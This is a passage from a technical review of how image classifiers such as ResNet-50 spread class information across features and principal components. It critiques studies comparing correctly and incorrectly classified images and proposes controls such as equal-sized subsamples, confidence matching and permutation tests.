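| Wong and colleagues | kept only the largest weights in the original layer | 10 | 58.5% |
| Wong and colleagues | removed those weights from the original layer | 2,038 | 55.2% |
| Wong and colleagues | retrained the output layer | about 20–30 | 72.2% |
| Wong and colleagues | retrained the output layer, then kept the largest weights | 10 | 69.8% |
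| Norrenbrock and colleagues | nothing | 2,048 | 76.1% |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | retrained the output layer | at most 5 on average | 62.2% |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | retrained the output layer, then the network | at most 5 on average | 76.7% |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | as above, output layer only, 50 shared features | at most 5 on average | 44.8% |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | as above, output layer and network, 50 shared features | at most 5 on average | 72.8% |

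Only the second and third rows show what happens when features are removed from an untouched network. The ten features with the largest weights, 0.5% of the total, preserve 79% of the original accuracy on their own. Removing them lowers accuracy by almost 19 percentage points, so they are clearly more important than average, but the other 2,038 features still preserve 75% of the original accuracy. Both sets therefore contain much of the information the network needs.

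The result varies between networks. In a wider ResNet, keeping only the top ten features per class preserved 94% of the accuracy (72.4% out of 77.1%). In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it preserved only 47% (29.0% out of 61.2%), less than the 57% preserved by keeping only the remaining features. The number of features a class needs in one network may therefore be a poor guide to the number it needs in another, even if both were trained on the same 1,000 classes.

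Retraining makes small numbers of features look much more adequate. With five features per class, the retrained network reached 76.7% accuracy, slightly higher than the original network, which did not get the additional training. This shows that a network can learn to recognise classes from very few features, not that the pretrained network did so. With only the output layer retrained, accuracy was 62.2%, though another table in the same paper gives 58.0% for what appears to be the same procedure.

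With 50 shared features, the logits can vary along at most 50 directions. This is enough for 72.8% accuracy after the network adapts. There are more than two million ways to choose five features out of 50, so each of the 1,000 classes can have a different set.

### Features are not components

The number of features a class uses can differ from the number of components it needs. Two features that always rise and fall together form one component. The elastic net tends to select such features together because it penalizes squared weights, so 20 selected features could represent fewer than 20 independent quantities. A single component also usually involves all 2,048 features to some extent, so a class that depends on one component could appear to need many features.

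The size of a weight is also an imperfect measure of a feature's importance. A feature with a large weight has little influence on the answer if its activity hardly changes, or if its weight is the same for rival classes. In the original layer, a different choice of ten features might therefore preserve more than the 58.5% preserved by the ten with the largest weights.

### Random neurons

If a few particular neurons held the information about a class, a random subset of neurons would do much worse than the full set. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested this on the penultimate features of networks trained on ImageNet. They picked neurons at random, trained a new output layer on them for another image collection, and compared its accuracy with that of a layer trained on all the neurons. The table shows the share of neurons needed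 to keep 90% of the full set's accuracy.

| Network | Penultimate features | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Different random subsets of the same size gave similar results, so the information is not concentrated in a few neurons. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy. It almost disappeared when they trained a ResNet-50 with only eight penultimate features. A new output layer then needed about 90% of the features to come close to the accuracy it reached with all eight.

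Below about 20% of the layer's size, the principal components with the most variance did better than an equal number of random neurons. Above that, random neurons were almost as good. Both did much better than the components with the least variance.

A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose every neuron's activity is the sum of a shared signal with a variance of 1 and independent noise with a variance of 4. The signal accounts for 20% of the variance of a single neuron, 83% for the average of 20 random neurons, and 96% for the average of 100. Averaging all 2,048 neurons raises this only to 99.8%. PCA would find the shared signal as the largest component, but averaging any 100 neurons would give nearly the same signal.

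Random neurons also did better than random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. But in Lu's experiment on GoogLeNet's outputs, random directions preserved the first answer as well as principal components did. The two studies used different layers and tasks, so we can't tell from either result which control would be harder to beat in a test on single ImageNet classes.

Adversarially trained networks had more of this redundancy than ordinary ones, which may explain why the top ten features preserved so little of the accuracy in Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network. If information about a class is spread over many similar neurons, a small set of them gives a noisy signal, but no single neuron is essential.

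### Components with little variance

The smallest components may still be useful, despite their poor performance in Nanda and colleagues' test. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, 2023) kept different numbers of principal components from each block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then trained three simple classifiers on them. One compared an image with its ten nearest neighbours, another with the average of each class, and the third was a support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries.

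In the first four blocks, the support vector machine kept improving as the researchers added components with less and less variance. The classifier based on class averages stopped improving after about 100 components, and the one based on neighbours got worse. Whether a component appears useful therefore depends on the classifier. The support vector machine is the most relevant comparison because it separates classes with flat boundaries, as a network's output layer does.

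In the last three of the eight blocks, by contrast, two or three components were enough for all three classifiers to reach 90% of their best accuracy. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that level accounted for only 20–40% of the variance.

Neural collapse predicts similar percentages. With ten classes, complete collapse produces nine equal components, so two carry 22% of the variance and three carry 33%. Ten tight clusters can remain separate in two or three dimensions, and a new classifier can learn where each one is. As the dog, wolf and car example showed, the network's own output layer might fail on the same components. The small count also can't be extrapolated to 1,000 classes, because they would be much harder to keep apart in so few dimensions.

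In *Principal Component Networks*, Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2022) show how well a network adapts to losing its low-variance components. They trained a wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 16 epochs, reduced its hidden layers to their high-variance components, and continued training until epoch 90. The smaller network had about 36% fewer trainable weights and reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the original. In VGG-19, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.3% with about 81% fewer weights.

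These networks still had most of their training ahead of them, so they had time to replace anything useful in the deleted components. Deleting the same components from a fully trained network could do more damage. Dey and colleagues removed components from AlexNet without retraining it. They showed that high-variance components matter for overall accuracy, but not that every class can do without the remaining components.

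### Differences between classes

Wong and colleagues plot the number of features each class uses in their sparse output layers, and the counts vary around an average of 20–30. But these layers were retrained, and the plot does not show why some classes use more features than others.

Nanda and colleagues provide indirect evidence that some classes are more sensitive than others. As they removed neurons, they measured the inequality in accuracy between classes using the Gini coefficient, which is zero if all classes are equally accurate. Inequality rose as overall accuracy fell, so the losses were concentrated in a few classes. The predictions also became less varied, as the classifier chose some answers more often. This could happen if classes with similar features merge, but they did not test that explanation.

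The number of close rivals a class has plausibly predicts how many components it needs. Suppose that for images of a certain class, only r other classes ever come close to having the highest logit. The classifier's prediction then depends on r logit differences, each of which depends on one direction in the space of penultimate features, so the classifier needs at most r directions to get these images right. If the five other spiders are the black widow's only close rivals, five directions are enough, whereas a breed of dog could need up to 119, one for each other breed. These directions are not necessarily principal components, so a class could need more than r principal components.

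Comparisons between tasks also support this. In Nanda and colleagues' table, the image collections with about 100 classes needed a larger share of the neurons than those with 10 or 37. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ten types of scene. Its original output layer was 83.6% accurate with only the top ten features per class, compared with 83.3% with all of them. Without the top ten, it was still 81.2% accurate. On ImageNet, both cuts lowered accuracy much more. However, these image collections also differ in other ways, and more classes doesn't always mean more close rivals.

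Visual variety within a class could have less effect than expected on how many components the class needs. It tends to raise the participation ratio of the features within the class, but most of this variation may not affect the network's answer. If no other class comes close, a network can recognise very varied pictures from a single direction that they all share. Variety matters more if the class has subgroups, such as hummingbirds at feeders and hummingbirds in flight, that the network recognises by different features.

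An analyst could compare the two predictors by running the keeping and deleting tests on all 1,000 classes of an untouched network, separately on two halves of the images. If the counts from the two halves agree, the differences between classes are probably real. The analyst could then check whether the counts rise with the number of close rivals, the variety of the pictures, or both. Each half would have only 25 validation images per class, so reliable counts for single classes would require more labelled images.

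## Comparing correctly and incorrectly classified images

Splitting a class into correctly and incorrectly classified images divides an already small sample. A class with 50 validation images and an accuracy of 76% has 38 correctly classified images and 12 errors. The two groups' components can differ because of the number of images in each group, the variety of wrong answers or the sorting itself, even if the network processes both kinds of image in the same way.

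### Equal group sizes

After centring, the 38 correctly classified images span at most 37 directions and the 12 misclassified images span at most 11. If the variance were spread evenly over these directions, explaining 90% of it would take 34 components for the correct images and 10 for the errors. The participation ratio also depends on the number of images. Under Chun and colleagues' approximation, a true value of 20 would be measured as about 13 with 38 images and 7.5 with 12.

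The simplest remedy is to draw 12 of the 38 correctly classified images at random, count their components, and repeat this a few hundred times. The analyst can then check whether the count for the misclassified images falls outside the range of these counts.

Pooling the classes gives larger samples, about 38,000 correct answers and 12,000 errors on the ImageNet validation set at 76% accuracy. Subtracting the average logits for each image's class and outcome removes the differences between class means. It also makes the variance look too small, by about 1/12 for the errors but only 1/38 for the correct images, so the comparison still needs equal numbers of correct and incorrect images from each class. The pooled result describes a typical class and may not hold for any particular one.

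### Errors with several different answers

All correctly classified husky images receive the same answer, but the errors may be spread over malamute, wolf, dogsled and others. These groups have different average logits, which adds directions to the errors' covariance. With pᵣ for the share of errors that received answer r, Cᵣ for the covariance within that group, mᵣ for its mean logits and m for the mean of all errors, the covariance of the errors is

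C = Σᵣ pᵣCᵣ + Σᵣ pᵣ(mᵣ − m)(mᵣ − m)ᵀ

The first sum is the average variation within the groups, and the second is the variation between them. With R different answers, the second sum adds at most R − 1 directions.

Suppose the misclassified images divide equally among four answers, and each group's mean logit for its own answer is 4 higher than in the other groups. The differences between groups then produce three components with a variance of 4 each. If the images within every group also vary along one further pattern with a variance of 4, the misclassified images have a participation ratio of 4. Correctly classified images that vary only along that same pattern have a participation ratio of 1.

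Subtracting its group's mean from each error removes the second sum, but it also greatly reduces the number of independent directions left in the data. For example, twelve errors with eight different answers leave at most four.

### Variance lost by sorting

The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive for every correct answer and negative for every error, so each group contains only part of the margin's full range. If the margin has a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, and 76% of it lies above zero, the groups look like this:

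| Images | Share | Mean margin | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 0.71 | 1 |
| correct | 76% | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| wrong | 24% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

The margin varies less within each group than across all images, and it varies least among the errors because they occupy a narrower part of the distribution. This can change the number of components considerably. Suppose the margin varies along one component with a variance of 1, and ten other components, independent of the margin, have a variance of 0.1 each. The participation ratio is 3.6 for all images, 6.0 for the correct ones and 9.8 for the errors. The errors seem to involve many more components, although all the images come from a single distribution.

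A simulation can show how large this effect should be. The analyst generates artificial logits from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the class's real logits, groups them by which logit is highest, and counts the components in each group. Only a difference larger than the simulated one needs another explanation. A covariance estimated from 50 images is rough, so it helps to pool the within-class variation of similar classes.

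### True label or predicted label

Grouping images by true label compares huskies that the classifier recognised with huskies that it did not, which is useful for studying why some huskies are hard to recognise. Grouping by predicted label compares huskies with malamutes and wolves that the classifier also labelled "husky". This is useful for testing whether the network's activity can warn of an error, because a user knows the classifier's answer but not the true label.

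When images are grouped by predicted label, the husky logit is the highest for both correct and incorrect images, so sorting them into correct and incorrect no longer cuts the margin at zero. But the errors now come from several true classes, and the covariance formula applies with r as the true class.

Some errors are also doubtful, because the predicted label may match another object in the picture. Repeating the comparison without such pictures would show whether they account for the difference.

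### Matching and permutation tests

Misclassified images tend to have lower confidence than correctly classified ones. If the components differ between the two groups only for this reason, they provide no information beyond the probabilities. To test this, the analyst pairs each misclassified image with a correctly classified one that has the same predicted class and a similar probability for that class, and leaves out errors without a good match.

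Matching images on the highest probability alone may not be enough. An image given a 50% probability of husky could have the other 50% on malamute, or 1% on each of 50 other classes. The gap between the two highest logits is zero in the first case and about 3.9 in the second, so matching on both the probability and this gap distinguishes the two cases.

A permutation test then checks whether a remaining difference could be due to chance. The analyst randomly swaps the labels "correct" and "wrong" within each pair, recalculates the difference in component counts, and repeats this thousands of times. If k of N random differences are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

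When images share a true label, their logits determine whether they are classified correctly, so the hypothesis that outcomes and logits are unrelated is false. Shuffling the outcomes without matching is therefore less informative for these images than for images that share a predicted label, where the hypothesis could be true. Testing 1,000 classes separately at a 5% threshold would produce about 50 positive results by chance, so a single test of the average difference over all classes is safer.

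### Similarity maps of output neurons

In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) come close to this comparison because they analyse output neurons by class and outcome. Their goal was to shrink networks by removing neurons or filters (pruning). They took their method from research on functional connectivity, the tendency of brain regions to be active together.

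Their main tests used a fully connected network for MNIST digits, with an accuracy of 98.5%, and two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, Conv2Net (72.7%) and Conv6Net (88.1%). All three have ten output neurons. For each class and outcome, the method works as follows:

1. Record the activity of every output neuron over the images.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each pair of neurons, which gives a map of ten rows and ten columns.
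3. Convert each similarity A into a connection strength, exp(−(1 − A)²/2σ²), where σ controls how quickly the strength falls as neurons become less similar.
4. Normalise the resulting matrix and take its second eigenvector. These ten numbers arrange the neurons on a line, with similarly connected neurons close together.
5. Subtract the errors' ten numbers from those of the correct images to get the class's contrast vector.

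The researchers compared the maps by eye. The maps for truck and automobile looked similar to each other and different from the map for dog. Within each class, the maps for correct and incorrect answers differed visibly. In a PCA of the contrast vectors of all classes, four components explained about 90% of the variation.

The visible differences are weak evidence of a different organisation. The truck neuron is the most active in every correctly classified truck picture but in none of the misclassified ones. This alone can change the maps, because the cosine similarities use activities that are not centred. The groups also differ greatly in size. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the digit network makes about 150 errors, which is about 15 per digit, compared with about 985 correct answers per digit. The paper reports no equal-sized subsamples, matching or permutation tests.

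The 90% figure is also less striking than it seems, because ten contrast vectors span at most nine directions after centring, and four components would explain more than 80% of the variation even if the vectors were random. The figure describes how the contrasts differ between classes, so it does not show how many components there are in the activity for either correctly or incorrectly classified images.

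The subtraction can also mislead because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Two identical patterns can come out with opposite signs and produce a large contrast, and the published formulas include no step to align the signs. The formulas also imply that the second eigenvector has both positive and negative entries, but the study reports only positive entries for some classes. The researchers may have rescaled these vectors or calculated them differently.

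The pruning results offer indirect support at best. With 70% of the parameters removed and only the output layer retrained, Conv6Net kept its full accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Conv2Net lost 7.7 percentage points. A competing method lost 6.2 points on Conv6Net and 5.1 on Conv2Net. These results show that the scores can be useful for pruning, but not that the contrast between right and wrong answers makes them useful. Repeating the procedure with shuffled outcomes would test whether it does. Illeperuma and colleagues did not test ImageNet because of limited computing power, and they leave open whether the method works for ResNets.

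### Tolerance to noise in VGG19

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, compared images that VGG19 classified correctly with images it misclassified. They measured how much noise they could add to a layer's activity before they could no longer recover the original image from it.

For each picture, they added random noise to the activity at ten levels. They then searched for an image whose activity matched the noisy version as closely as possible. A reconstruction counted as successful if its correlation distance from the original picture (1 minus the correlation between their pixels) was below 0.1. The representation size is the largest change in activity, also measured as a correlation distance, that still allowed a successful reconstruction. In VGG19's lower layers, many pictures could still be reconstructed after a change of 0.7.

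The comparison used eight correctly classified and eight misclassified images from the ImageNet validation set. The correctly classified images had consistently larger representation sizes, particularly in the later layers. Images of pure random noise had a representation size of zero in every layer.

Eight images per group is too few to describe 1,000 classes. The selection also exaggerates the contrast, because an image counted as an error only if the correct class was missing from the network's top five answers, which leaves out errors where it ranked second to fifth. The researchers did not match the groups by class or confidence. Images with a simple layout might be easier both to reconstruct and to classify, which would produce the same result.

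Representation size also measures something different from the number of components. The researchers link it to redundancy, meaning that many neurons carry the same information. Activity with few components can be highly redundant, so correctly classified images could have larger representations but fewer components than misclassified ones. The study did not count components, and it examined the convolutional layers, not the output neurons.

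### Spurious features in wrong answers

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) makes a much larger comparison using the penultimate features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It uses the human labels described earlier, which mark each class's five most important features as either core (part of the object) or spurious.

The researchers grouped images by predicted label. For the class "airship", for example, they compared real airships that the network recognised with other objects that it called airships. They averaged the activity of the class's core features in each group, did the same for its spurious features, and calculated a relative difference:

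(average for errors − average for correct images) / the larger of the two

If a spurious feature averages 0.9 in the errors and 0.6 in the correct images, the relative difference is 0.33. The paper gives results for 324 classes with at least one feature of each kind, though its other figures imply 342 such classes.

| Errors compared with correct answers | Classes |
|---|---|
| spurious features higher, core features lower | 84 |
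| spurious features lower, core features higher | 17 |
| any other result | 223 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that spurious features hurt more often than they help. This was so in 84 of the 101 classes where the two differences had opposite signs, which is 83%, although they report 85%. Those 84 classes are 26% of all 324. In one example, the network misclassified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of what looked like a cloudy sky. In another, a flame helped it recognise a matchstick that was mostly outside the picture.

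The way the researchers chose the images affects the comparison. For each class and labelled feature, their test set contains the 65 images of that class in which the feature was most active. Airship pictures were therefore chosen for strong airship features, and fireboat pictures for strong fireboat features. This raises the averages of both core and spurious airship features among the correct answers. The lower core activity in the errors is partly a result of this selection. The higher spurious activity is more convincing, because the selection favours the opposite result.

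Some of the pattern also follows from grouping images by predicted label. An image is classified as an airship only if its airship logit is high, so if its core features are weak, something else must raise the logit. The test images probably came from the network's training data, because the training and test parts of the dataset together contain 1,281,167 images, exactly as many as the ImageNet training set.

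These are averages of single features, so they don't show whether errors involve more or fewer components. Applying class-wise neural PCA to the same images could show whether groups of spurious features rise together when the network misclassifies an image.

### Hidden activity between clusters

*Coloring the Black Box* (Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019) examined where misclassified images lie in a map of a network's hidden activity. One network, with 12 hidden layers of 200 neurons each, classified MNIST digits with 96.6% accuracy, which implies about 340 errors on the test set. The other, a convolutional network, classified CIFAR-10 images with 76.2% accuracy, which implies about 2,400 errors.

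The researchers combined the activities of all 12 hidden layers of the digit network into one list of 2,400 numbers per image. For the CIFAR-10 network, they used only the last three hidden layers, which have 1,536 neurons in total. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, reduced each list to two numbers, which were the image's coordinates on the map.

Images of the same class formed clusters, and misclassified images tended to lie between them. For example, a 4 that the network classified as a 2 produced weak activity and lay between the clusters for 4 and 2. A 6 that it classified as a 4 activated neurons associated with both digits.

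Pardo and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the size of the classifier's error from the two coordinates. For both training and test images, the estimates were high in the areas between clusters, where most errors occurred. This suggests that hidden activity in small networks can be used to predict their errors.

The result may provide little information beyond the classifier's own confidence. The output neurons compute their activity from the last hidden layer, so an image halfway between two clusters will often have similar logits for both classes. Comparing correctly and incorrectly classified images with equal confidence would show whether their positions still differ. The study also does not show how many components the errors involve, because the researchers fixed the number of coordinates at two.

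None of these four studies counts the components in a large pretrained classifier's outputs separately for correct and incorrect classifications within each class. They therefore do not show whether incorrect classifications involve more components than correct ones, fewer, or the same number.

### Distance from the dominant components

If correct answers mostly follow a few dominant patterns, an image that fits these patterns poorly might be more likely to get a wrong answer. To measure the fit, an analyst reconstructs the image's logits from the first k components and takes the length of the remainder:

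distance = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

Here x is the vector of the image's centred logits, and the columns of V are the k components. The dog, wolf and car example from the first section shows why this may work poorly for errors. The dominant component in that example raises the dog and wolf logits together. The table gives three images' logits relative to the average and their distance from that component.

| Image | dog | wolf | car | Distance |
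|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear picture of a dog | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| picture between dog and wolf | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| unfamiliar object | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.0 |

The unfamiliar object has the largest distance, but the picture most likely to be confused between dog and wolf has the smallest. Clear dogs and clear wolves differ along the smaller component (1, −1, 0), which adds to their distance. An ambiguous picture has almost no strength along this component. Keeping the component as well would reduce the distance to zero for both clear and ambiguous pictures, so the measure could not tell them apart.

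Illeperuma and colleagues prove a result for pruned networks that connects distance with the margin. Let γ be the margin of a correct answer and B the length of the longest weight vector in the output layer. If the penultimate features change by a distance ε, no logit changes by more than Bε, so the gap between any two logits shrinks by at most 2Bε. The answer therefore stays the same if

ε < γ / (2B)

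For example, with a margin of 3 and B = 1.5, any change shorter than 1 does not change the answer. Likewise, if an image's features are closer to their dominant components than the limit, those components alone give the same answer as the full network. The argument also holds for a wrong answer if γ is its lead over the next class, so a short distance relative to the margin shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct.

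The four studies did not test whether distance can detect errors. A direct test could use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen misclassified image has a larger distance than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. This should be compared with the AUC of the classifier's confidence, preferably among images with the same predicted class. With 12 errors and 38 correct answers, an AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a reliable result requires many classes.

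### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar input is one unlike the training images, such as a photograph of a face given to a network trained on digits. Detecting such an input is a different task from detecting an error on a familiar one. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021) tested the same scores on both tasks in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*.

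They trained a classifier together with a second network that turns the classifier's hidden activity back into an image. The classifier then processes this new image, and the cycle can repeat. Choosing different layers at each step gives many slightly different answers for the same original image. The score is the entropy of these answers, which is zero if they all agree and rises as they spread over more classes.

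The researchers compared this method with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off neurons to get varied answers, and with an ensemble of separately trained networks. The table gives the AUC for separating errors or unfamiliar inputs from the rest. CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs.

| Training images | What the score should detect | Decoded pictures | Dropout | Ensemble |
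|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | errors | 0.869 | 0.878 | 0.531 |
| MNIST | clothing pictures | 0.812 | 0.888 | 0.534 |
| MNIST | faces | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.675 |
| CelebA | errors | 0.692 | 0.657 | 0.605 |
| CelebA | digits | 0.647 | 0.548 | 0.591 |
| CelebA | people with hats | 0.604 | 0.519 | 0.526 |

For the last row, Wu and colleagues excluded all pictures of people with hats from training. On CelebA, dropout was moderately good at detecting errors but close to chance at detecting hats, so success on one task does not guarantee success on the other.

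The error rows need some caution because each method was scored on its own errors. On MNIST, the dropout method was 91.3% accurate and the decoding method 97.5%, so dropout made more than three times as many errors, some of which may have been easier to detect. The score also measures disagreement between answers, not distance from components. The results show that internal activity can help detect errors, at least on these three image collections, but not that the dominant components are responsible.

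### Class geometry and new tasks

Components can also help predict how well a whole network will handle new classes. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied this by treating the penultimate features of each class as a cloud of points. They measured the clouds' shape using only images of the classes the network had learned.

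Their measures come from a theory about how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Imagine projecting the features onto fewer and fewer random directions. The critical number N is the smallest number of directions at which the clouds are still separable at least half the time. For P classes, the theory gives

N = PD / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

D is the effective dimension of the clouds and R is their effective radius. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the classes easier to separate. With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.5, the critical number is 20, and halving D reduces it to 10. Unlike the participation ratio, the effective dimension gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.

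Chou and colleagues trained networks of five designs, with various settings, on datasets such as CIFAR-10. They then tested how well the networks' features worked for unfamiliar classes, such as those of CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original classes could differ markedly on the new ones. Lower effective dimension and lower utility predicted worse results, and the geometric measures were much better predictors than the original accuracy.

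They then examined 20 ImageNet model designs available with two sets of pretrained weights. The newer weights are more accurate on ImageNet. In designs where the older weights had a higher effective dimension and utility, they also did better on new classes.

This seems to conflict with Ansuini and colleagues' finding that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate on ImageNet, but their result concerned classes the networks had learned. By the formula above, a lower dimension makes those classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that it can also reflect features that are too specialised to the original task and so work less well for new classes.

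The measures describe a whole network, so they cannot be used to identify which of its answers are wrong. Two networks could have the same effective dimension and make errors on completely different images. Calculating the dimension separately for correct and incorrect answers would be a new analysis, and it would need equal group sizes, matching and permutation tests, like any other dimension count.
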